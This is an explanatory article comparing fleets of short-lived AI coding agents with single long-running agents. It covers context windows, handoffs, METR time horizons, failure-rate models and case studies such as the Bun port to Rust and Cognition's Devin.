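# Parallel fleets of short-lived AI agents versus single long-running agents

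## What a fleet of agents is, and what a long-running agent is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a situation, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and chooses again. People now give agents whole projects in software, research and mathematics. A long-running agent stays on one project for many hours or days. A fleet is a group of agents that work on parts of a project at the same time. Its members are often short-lived, each starting on one bounded piece of work and ending when that piece is done. Builders of these systems disagree about which arrangement works better. Their disagreement bears on the larger question of whether the demand for long projects rewards agents that can pursue an aim for weeks or only agents that are very good at tasks that take an afternoon.

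### The loop, and why it fills up

Bolin, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the mechanism in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and rules for stopping. It builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note about the current folder, and the user's request. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model responds with an ordinary message and no tool call, which ends the turn.

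In this design, the model retains nothing between calls. Anything an agent seems to remember about its work is text in the prompt, which grows with every command and result. If each step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the *n*th prompt is about *nk* tokens long, and all *n* prompts together total about *kn*²/2. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation but doesn't shorten the prompt. The model's context window limits the combined input and output tokens in one call. Two hundred steps at 2,000 tokens each add up to 400,000 tokens, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

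A bigger window has limited benefit because models get worse at recalling what is in the window as it fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "context rot". The decline is gradual and differs between models, but Anthropic's engineers found it in all of them. So builders want to keep the window fairly empty, and they have three ways to continue the work.

The most direct method is compaction. The model summarises its history, the harness drops the original, and the same agent continues from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards old tool output, and adds back the five files the agent opened most recently. The danger is that the summary can omit a detail that seems trivial at the time but matters a day later.

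Another way is to save the state of the work in files, clear the window completely and start a new session that reads the files. This is a handoff, which means passing unfinished work from one agent or session to another through a message, a summary or a file.

The work can also go to several agents. A coordinator (also "orchestrator", "planner" or "lead") divides the goal into tasks, assigns them and judges the results. Each worker, or "subagent", does its task in its own fresh context window. According to Anthropic, a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens on its search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the coordinator's window holds the findings but not the search itself. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a feature that saves the model from coordinating turn by turn. The model first writes a script, which then determines what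 runs next and stores the intermediate results. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* also covers the simpler case in which a person hands out independent tasks and checks back later.

Compaction and a fresh session are nearly the same in principle, since both replace a long history with a short one, but the difference can matter in practice. An Anthropic engineer building applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model started wrapping up its work early as it approached what it estimated to be the limit of its context window. Starting a fresh session fixed this, but compaction did not. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, and the engineer stopped using resets.

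### Three lengths that people confuse

"Long" can refer to the calendar time of a project, the life of one agent's context, or the time a skilled human would need. These can differ greatly. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, had Claude agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.) *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the calendar time as 11 days and estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. The method did not require any agent's context to last 11 days, because the job ran as about 50 scripted workflows in which agents wrote, reviewed or repaired one piece at a time.

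Calendar time depends heavily on how many agents run at once. The lifespan of a context is better measured in tokens than in hours, because an agent that waits three hours for a test run to finish uses almost none of its context window while waiting.

Human time is the basis of the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, times them, has the agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. With the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis, the curve is

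P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

METR (2026) describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at 50% success, so an agent with a two-hour horizon could be busy for ten minutes or for a day. METR adds that agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. Because the labour has to be serial, METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which anyone could share out, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A team's year of work on Bun is therefore not evidence of a one-year time horizon.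 METR could not have measured one anyway, because its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, as it warned in May 2026.

### Many does not mean short-lived

The number of agents and the life of each agent vary separately, and all four combinations exist.

| | Each agent has a short life | Each agent has a long life |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | Codex adds a diagram to a README and stops | One coding agent writes a whole application in a continuous session of several hours |
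| **Many agents** | Dozens of workers port Bun to Rust, a piece at a time | Each worker moves one service of a large codebase to a new framework, then stays on for further assignments |

The application builder isn't quite a single-agent example, because although one agent wrote the code, a planning agent wrote the specification and a testing agent checked the result. The long-lived fleet comes from Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), which distinguishes subagents from "teammates" by lifespan. A subagent ends once it has returned its result, while a teammate stays alive across many assignments and gets to know its own service, including the service's dependencies and usual test failures.

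The table also doesn't show that a chain of short sessions can look like one long-running agent. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes a popular version called the Ralph loop. The agent picks a task from a list, makes the change, runs the tests, commits the code if they pass, and then loses its entire context. A fresh session takes the next task, with only the commit history, a progress log, the task list and a file of lessons about the codebase carried over. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's harness of November 2025 worked similarly. An initial agent turned a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a feature list, a progress file, a code repository and a start-up script, and each later coding session began by reading up on the work so far. Someone who runs such a loop overnight and finds a branch full of working commits in the morning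 can't easily tell it from a single agent that worked all night.

Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, calls the whole chain a long-running agent, and thinks anyone can build a working one in an evening from a short script and a data file. Under a stricter definition, the chain is a series of short-lived agents with good notes. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the harness assembles even a single unbroken session from stored text at every step. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that takes this further by keeping the full record of a session in a log outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The arrangements differ mainly in how much of the earlier text reaches the next step, and in who or what selects it.

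### One migration, done both ways

Moving a codebase to a new framework or language is a good example to follow because the job is long, common and easy to picture. Bun, for example, had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote the outcome into a rulebook, PORTING.md. Zig leaves programmers to free memory by hand, whereas Rust's compiler requires the code to make clear how long each piece of data stays valid. So agents worked this out for each data field in the codebase and put the answers in a table, LIFETIMES.tsv. After a trial on three files, the fleet started work, with 16 agents in each of four separate copies of the code. An earlier attempt had failed within minutes, when agents sharing one copy began undoing each other's changes. In the new setup, one agent translated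 each file, two others looked for faults in the new code without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that the translation took about two days, after which nothing compiled, and that fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours. The next step was Bun's own test suite, which happened to be written in a language that neither version depended on.

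A worker's context held almost nothing of lasting importance, because the decisions were in the rulebook and the table, and the finished work was on disk. In its general guide to migrations, Anthropic recommends keeping even the list of remaining work on disk. A script checks which translated files exist and queues the rest, so the job can stop and resume at any point. The compiler's error list then becomes the next queue, followed by the failing tests. If reviewers keep finding the same mistake, someone adds a sentence to the rulebook and agents redo the affected files.

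A single long-running agent doing the same job needs no rulebook at the start. It opens a file, works out how Zig's clean-up code should look in Rust, and still has that decision in its context when it opens the next file. The original request, the decisions, the failed attempts and the reasons behind them are all in its context window, and only the code is on disk. When the window fills, compaction leaves the agent with a summary and a few recent files. A convention it set early on survives if the summary includes it or if the agent can infer it from code it has already written. A log outside the window would let the agent look up the reason for the convention, if it realises there is something to look up.

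That would happen many times. Anthropic counts 690 million output tokens for the Bun port, and an agent that wrote a tenth of that would fill a million-token window about 69 times, before counting anything it read. It would also be slow. Sixty-four agents working for two days make 128 agent-days, so one agent at the same pace would need about four months for the translation, or perhaps one month if it skipped the reviews and corrections. These estimates are crude, but they are reason enough not to port Bun this way if speed matters. The advantage of a single agent is that it can connect a crash in one file with a choice it made in another, even if nobody wrote down the reason for that choice.

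### Does anyone need the long-lived agent?

A company that pays for a migration wants working code, regardless of how long each agent runs. If it can get a month's worth of output from pieces that each take a day or less, it may not need an agent that holds a goal for weeks. This question involves two abilities. Local competence is skill at finishing a bounded, well-specified piece of work. Sustained goal pursuit is keeping one aim, and acting consistently on it, over a long period and many obstacles. A fleet of short-lived workers needs local competence. Whether the project also needs an agent capable of sustained goal pursuit depends on what else can keep the work directed at its goal.

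The Bun port is good evidence that a person, a rulebook and a test suite can keep agents working toward a goal that the agents don't keep track of themselves. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output himself, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the workflow that had produced it. The test suite determined when the port was finished. Migrations are close to the best case for this arrangement because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the files are mostly independent, the old code serves as a specification, and the tests can check the result. A new product has no old code to copy, and an open research question may not even have an agreed test for success. The port is rather weak evidence about projects that lack these supports.

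### Persistence is not coherence

Engineers often use "coherence" to mean that an agent stays on task, as Anthropic does. In decision theory, an agent's preferences are coherent if a single utility function can represent them. Such a function assigns a number *u*(*x*) to every outcome *x* so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value, Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this function exists if the preferences meet a few conditions. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. Someone who instead prefers C to A would pay a little to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and end up with the original item and less money.

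Persistence and coherence don't imply each other. A program that ranks chess moves by one fixed scoring rule, plays the best one and shuts down has consistent preferences over those moves for the second it runs, but pursues nothing afterwards. An agent could also be persistent but incoherent. It might spend three weeks porting software without losing focus, yet give up speed for readability in one module and readability for speed in the next, in ways that no single ranking could justify. A fleet whose workers all follow the same rulebook might make those trade-offs more consistently, even though no worker lasts beyond a single file.

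## The view that long projects are bundles of shorter tasks

A fleet of short-lived agents can do a year's work only if the work can be divided into pieces that such agents can finish. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it usually can, and that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and forecasts AI progress, wrote the post in March 2026, when her January forecasts for the whole year already looked too cautious.

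### Why a month divides better than an hour

An hour of debugging one failing test would go badly if one person wrote the print statement, another read the error message and a third changed the code, because each step depends on everything before it. One person would probably be fastest at a day's task too, such as writing a simple browser game. The game has visible parts, but they depend on each other. Whoever writes the game logic needs to know how the graphics work, and whoever handles the player's input ends up changing the main loop.

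A month-long project is easier to divide than a shorter one. A design document and a list of tickets would help even someone working alone, and several people could build an online shop's checkout and inventory panel at the same time. Companies nearly always break years of work into milestones and assign them to different people.

On this view, very few tasks are a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour long. Cotra allows one possible exception, a mathematician who works on a conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. She suspects that most big software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size moving. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, worker agents would each do a piece, and with good records no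 agent would need to understand the whole project. This is close to Eric Drexler's older picture of advanced AI as a collection of bounded services.

Cotra thinks splitting long projects into short tasks probably won't fully work. Even teams that log every task in a tracker benefit a lot from members who have a feel for the bigger picture. She says that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that feel to carry it out might itself be a two-month task.

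That doubt is more serious than its brief mention suggests. Two months is roughly 350 working hours, over four times the length of the 80-hour tasks that the extreme version relies on, so the coordinator would still have a long task. The argument survives if agents can also share the work of dividing the project, or if dividing it takes no work. It took almost none in the Bun port, where the old code was already split into files. Cotra counters that agents are much cheaper and more patient than people, so they can do far more documentation and task-tracking than any human team would tolerate. She thinks this might be enough for a surprisingly wide range of software projects, but is unsure how far it will go.

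### Measuring a task by how long a team needs

If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, the number of hours one person would need is not a good measure of difficulty. In a footnote, Cotra borrows her METR colleague Tom Cunningham's example of counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. One reader might take ten hours, but 300 readers with a page each could do it in a minute. Cunningham proposes measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need.

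For the debugging hour, team time and solo time are the same. They have also been close for all of METR's tasks, which take from a second to perhaps 20 hours and which METR designed to be hard to split among several people. For longer tasks, the two could diverge quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs a week to do what takes one person a month, and two months to do what takes one person three years. An agent that advanced from the first project to the second would have improved about ninefold in team time and 36-fold in solo time. This is why Cotra expected the solo-time measure to start growing faster than exponentially "about now" if Cunningham was right.

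Team time is a better measure in principle, but it is harder to obtain because nobody will hire 50 engineers to redo a project for a benchmark. Human teams also spend some of their time on meetings and on getting newcomers up to speed, and these activities take up a different share of agents' time.

### How large a piece could be in late 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, updated METR's results with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold a year.

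The acceleration that Cunningham's idea predicts hasn't appeared. Cotra put the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months, practically the same as before. This is weak evidence against the idea, because a suite of tasks chosen for being hard to divide is poorly suited to detecting the effect, and the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

The models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models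 probably lag on this kind of work because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training, is hard to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm.

Dividing a project is that kind of work. A bad division may look fine for weeks, until the finished pieces don't fit together. So the November results suggest that workers can take on pieces up to a week long if someone can check the outcome, but that the same progress helps the agent dividing the project much less.

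The right task size also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, gives figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured agents on the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run trained models. A coordinator that divided all of this work into equal pieces would waste effort on some pieces and fail to get others done.

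### Half-lives

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the question of why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't finish a 16-hour task by doing two of them. He answers it with the simplest model in survival analysis, which assumes that the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This amount, the half-life, is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would therefore have a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

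With only one adjustable number, the model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord guessed that people may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, though he noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

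In this model, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon. If "consistently" in Cotra's argument means nine times in ten, agents that consistently do 80-hour tasks need a 50% horizon of about 530 hours. A horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months reaches that length in a little over a year.

### What splitting gains, in numbers

Ord's model makes it possible to calculate when splitting pays. Suppose a project would take a skilled person *T* hours, and a coordinator cuts it into *n* equal pieces. If *H* is the workers' 50% time horizon, a worker gets one piece right with probability

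*q* = 2^(−(*T*/*n*)/*H*)

Suppose also that a perfect check follows each piece, that a piece gets up to *r* tries, and that each handoff has a probability *h* of passing on everything the next worker needs. (Small *h* now stands for handoffs and no longer for the horizon.) All *r* tries fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*r*, and there are *n* − 1 handoffs, so the whole project succeeds with probability

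*P* = [1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*]^*n* × *h*^(*n*−1)

For a 40-hour project, a 10-hour horizon, three tries and *h* = 0.97, an illustrative value, the results are:

| Pieces | Hours per piece | One try at a piece | Up to three checked tries | Every handoff intact | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6.25% | 17.6% | 100% | 18% |
| 4 | 10 | 50% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 53% |
| 8 | 5 | 70.7% | 97.5% | 80.8% | 66% |
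| 16 | 2.5 | 84.1% | 99.6% | 63.3% | 59% |

Without checks, the advantage disappears. With one unchecked try at each piece, the chance that all the pieces are right is *q*^*n*, which equals 2^(−*T*/*H*) however many pieces there are. That is 6.25% here, and handoffs can only lower it. Smaller pieces help because a check finds the mistake early and a retry repeats five hours of work instead of 40. They also save work overall. If a failed try takes as much work as a successful one, up to three tries at the undivided project take about 113 hours on average, compared with at most 55 for eight pieces.

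The best size for a piece turns out not to depend on the length of the project. Taking logarithms and writing *x* for the length of a piece gives

ln *P* = (*T*/*x*) × [ln(1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*) + ln *h*] − ln *h*

and since *q* depends only on *x*/*H*, so does the best choice of *x*, for a given *r* and *h*. With three tries and 3% lost per handoff it is about 0.45 of the horizon, or four and a half hours in the example. Agents with a 40-hour horizon should therefore get pieces of about 18 hours, a little over two working days. They would have much less to gain from dividing this particular project, since two pieces give 92% and one piece 87.5%.

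Under the same equation, each additional piece multiplies the chance of success by about 0.95 at the best piece length. A 400-hour project, ten times longer than the example, would therefore succeed about 1% of the time. More tries would make each piece more likely to succeed but wouldn't improve the handoffs. Cotra's extreme version would work only if handoffs lost almost nothing, or if someone noticed what was lost and restored it.

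### Can a retry fix the failure?

The formula assumes perfect checks. If the check passes one faulty piece in five, the figure for eight pieces drops from 66% to 39%. Good checks may also explain some of the longest jobs that agents have finished. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing software projects that would take people months to years, with only moderately sophisticated harnesses. It tentatively put the 50% horizon for a class of easily checked software tasks at a month or more as of March 2026. For the best model it had measured at the time, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours on its ordinary suite. The harnesses and tasks both differed, so the checks can't explain the whole gap.

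It also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts, which looks doubtful. Cotra reports that when METR ran Claude Opus 4.6 six times on each of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved four tasks every time, ten only some of the time and five never. More tries are useful only for the ten. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

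Suppose half of the failures on five-hour pieces come from pieces the agent can't do at all. Then about 15% of pieces are impossible for the agent, and the chance of finishing the project in eight pieces falls from 66% to 22%. The chance of finishing the undivided project falls only from 18% to 15%, so most of the benefit of splitting disappears. A sensible coordinator would respond to repeated failure by cutting the piece differently or giving it to a stronger model or a person, but that requires judgment about why the piece failed.

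OpenAI's figures suggest the same. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR-based estimates suggest, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google at an 80% success rate. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. If the failure rate were constant, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would mean a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and only an 8% chance of completing a three-hour job. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of jobs around that length. Naam's adjustment may account for some of the mismatch, but a mixture of jobs that agents nearly always complete and jobs that they nearly always fail would also produce it.

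The horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. With eight pieces, that range of horizons puts the example anywhere between 19% and 79%.

Very small pieces may not be much easier than somewhat larger ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Cutting a half-hour task into two-minute pieces would therefore add handoffs and barely improve the reliability of each piece.

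### Does an agent get worse as it goes on?

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, after later curve fits led him to conclude that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If that is true of an agent working through a single task, it favors letting the agent continue, because an agent that has survived ten hours is less likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Suppose the risk in the 40-hour example falls about as steeply as such fits allow for the best models (a Weibull shape of 0.6). One unchecked agent would then succeed 20% of the time, and eight unchecked workers only 2%. With checks and three tries, the undivided project would succeed 49% of the time and the project split into eight pieces 54%, so splitting it would hardly be worth the trouble.

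Zhao shows that time-horizon curves can't support the conclusion. Suppose some tasks are harder per hour than others, but the risk of failure per hour stays constant within each task. An agent would solve many tasks of both kinds when they are short, but nearly all its successes on long tasks would be on easy ones. The curve would therefore flatten as if the risk fell with time. Zhao proves that a typical horizon curve fits steady, falling or rising risk within tasks equally well.

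Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information, because they show how much of the variation is between tasks. Zhao found no model in METR's data whose repeated runs demonstrate a falling risk. The runs indicate a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older release, but the evidence from the newer release is less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence of a rising risk disappeared for all ten of the strongest models.

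If a rising risk of failure comes from mistakes that pile up, it would favour short-lived workers even without checks. But the risk could also rise because long tasks are harder per hour, in which case a fresh worker given one piece would face the same difficulty. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to observe the same task at several lengths.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, first released in 2025. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It already had the plan and all the facts, so any failure was a failure of execution. Models that were nearly perfect on one turn still became less accurate as the turns went by.

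To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made next, and making models larger didn't fix this. A worker that starts with an empty context has no earlier errors to influence it, which is an argument for fresh starts. But models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected in the same experiments, and today's agents run on models of that kind, so the argument is weaker now than it was for the models of 2024.

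An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. A gain that is barely measurable on a test of single steps therefore lets the agent complete jobs ten times as long with the same reliability.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task as far as possible. Meyerson and colleagues tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got 99.8% of moves right would almost certainly fail within a few thousand moves.

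MAKER gives every move to a new agent, which sees the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. Several agents answer the same question, and the system accepts the first answer to get *k* votes ahead. If each agent is right with probability *p*, and the wrong votes all go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

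With *p* = 0.998 and *k* = 3, the system accepts a wrong move about eight times in a billion, so it solves the full puzzle correctly about 99% of the time. It also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong. It completed all the moves without a mistake, using a small, cheap model.

The puzzle is about as easy to split as a task can be. Its decomposition is known before the work starts, and its entire state fits into a few lines, so a handoff loses nothing and *h* is effectively 1. With *h* = 1 and reliable error correction, smaller pieces are always safer and a project can be any length. Each move also has exactly one right answer, so votes can accumulate on it. By contrast, two good programmers asked for the same function would write different code, and counting votes wouldn't settle which version to keep. Voting also fails if the agents share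 a misunderstanding, because they will agree on the wrong answer.

Agents have since finished large jobs without a list of moves. In the Bun port, no rule determined the next line of Rust. The formula treats any bad handoff as ruining the project, but when a worker in the port missed a decision, the result was often a compiler error or a failing test, which another worker repaired. That makes 3% per handoff too pessimistic for projects with good tests. When tests can't detect a missed decision, as with a design choice whose reason nobody wrote down, the mistake stays in the product.

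## The view that one agent should keep the whole context

Splitting a project among agents helps only if each handoff passes on nearly everything the next agent needs. Some developers doubt that handoffs can pass on that much, because an agent makes many small decisions that nobody thinks to write down. They would rather have one agent do the work from start to finish with its whole history in context.

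Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made the best-known case for keeping the whole context in one agent in his June 2025 post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, quotes his two principles. The first is to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the complete record of what an agent read, did and saw. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions cause trouble.

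### Two workers, one game

Yan's example is a request to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. A coordinator asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first worker misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second worker's bird doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

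Giving both workers the original request would probably prevent the Mario background. In real projects, though, the request comes out of a long conversation and many tool calls, so Yan would pass on the full trace. Even with the full trace, workers running at the same time can't see what each other is doing, so the bird and the background may still clash in style. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) reports an interview in which Yan said the same happens in ordinary software, where parallel workers choose incompatible interfaces or write the same code twice.

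Small chances of disagreement add up quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose two workers must settle the same question without consulting each other, and each picks the more obvious of two answers 90% of the time. They agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, but they agree on all of 20 such questions only 2% of the time. If each picks the obvious answer 99% of the time, as two copies of one model with strong habits might, the chance of agreeing on all 20 rises to 67%. Copying the request to both workers helps only with questions that the request answers.

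Yan proposed a single agent that takes every action in sequence, so that each decision can take account of all the earlier ones. For jobs that outgrow the context window, he suggested having another model compress the history into its key details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained a small model for this, and he warned that this kind of compression was hard to get right.

The game is an illustration, not an experiment, and it puts its workers at a disadvantage because they have no style guide and can't see each other's files. The agents that ported Bun had a rulebook that settled many such questions before the work began. But a rulebook covers only the decisions that someone foresaw or reviewers later caught, and Yan's argument still applies to the rest.

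Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, thinks the real problem is coupling, meaning how much one piece of work depends on another. He considers it safe to split up reading but not writing, because agents that search different parts of a codebase can't break each other's work, while agents that edit it can. Coupling fits the example better than a shortage of context does, since the workers still clash after both have received everything. It also fits Anthropic's description of how Claude Code usually works, in which the main agent edits the files itself and sends subagents to search the code or look into separate questions.

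### What Cognition has built since

Yan limited his claim to 2025, when, he wrote, "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems". He expected agents to get better at passing context to each other as they got better at communicating with people, and thought this would eventually allow much more parallel work.

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways. Yan now argued on Cognition's blog that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists three arrangements of this kind. In the first, a separate agent reviews what the coding agent wrote. In the second, a small, fast model does most of the work and queries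 a larger, more expensive "smart friend" model about the hard parts. In the third, a manager agent delegates to other agents.

Devin's reviewer departs further from Yan's 2025 principle of sharing everything than the slogan suggests. It starts with a clean context and deliberately doesn't get the coding agent's history. According to the blog gu-log, it finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and about 58% of them are severe. These figures, which are the company's own, show that a second look is worthwhile. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from the clean context, because they include no comparison with a reviewer that had the full history.

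Cognition has since gone further, and advertises in *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* that Devin splits a big task across parallel cloud agents and manages them. In November 2026 the company launched Devin Bots. Shao (2026) describes them, in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, as persistent managers for teams of Devin agents. For example, a customer can ask a Bot for an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides up the work, assigns it, and keeps the Android app up to date as the iPhone app changes. The company says a Bot remembers context for weeks and contacts people when it needs a decision.

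So Cognition has changed its verdict and part of its reasoning. Agents that build an app together are presumably all writing code, which is hard to reconcile with single-threaded writes unless one agent controls what enters the main version. The remaining part of the 2025 view is that something should keep the whole history, which the manager does in Devin Bots.

### Five roles or one agent

Graham Neubig, who works on the open-source agent framework OpenHands, objected to a different way of dividing work, in which agents have fixed roles. His *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written when GPT-4o was a leading model, uses CodeR, a system for fixing software bugs, as its example. In CodeR, a manager writes the plan, a "reproducer" writes code that triggers the bug, a "fault localizer" finds the files responsible, an editor changes them, and a verifier decides whether the bug is gone.

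This works well as long as the problem fits the structure. But if the verifier's checks suggest that the bug is really in another file, it has no tool for searching the code, because searching is the localizer's job. The localizer may also have passed on only a summary that left out a clue the editor needed. And the developers have to maintain five prompts, and perhaps five sets of code.

Neubig proposed giving one capable model general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web, so that it could do all five jobs and return to an earlier one when needed. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* later supported his case against splitting work by role. When Anthropic tried separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic advises dividing work by the context it needs, so the agent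 that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the reasoning behind the code in its context.

Neubig thought the instructions were the hard part. OpenHands joined all the prompts together, which made every call more expensive and risked distracting the model with irrelevant text. He suggested that an agent could instead retrieve the right instructions for each task, though he knew of little research on this.

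### Skills in place of specialised workers

Skills are now the usual way to do that. A skill is a folder with written instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts or reference files. At the start, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only if it needs them.

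Suppose a company has 40 procedures, each with 3,000 tokens of instructions and a 50-token description. Including all the instructions would add 120,000 tokens to every prompt. With skills, the agent starts with only the descriptions, which take 2,000 tokens, and has 5,000 tokens after it opens one skill. In *How to Create Effective Agent Skills*, Michelini and Neubig (2026) recommend skills for repetitive jobs with a fixed procedure, such as adding tests or upgrading old libraries.

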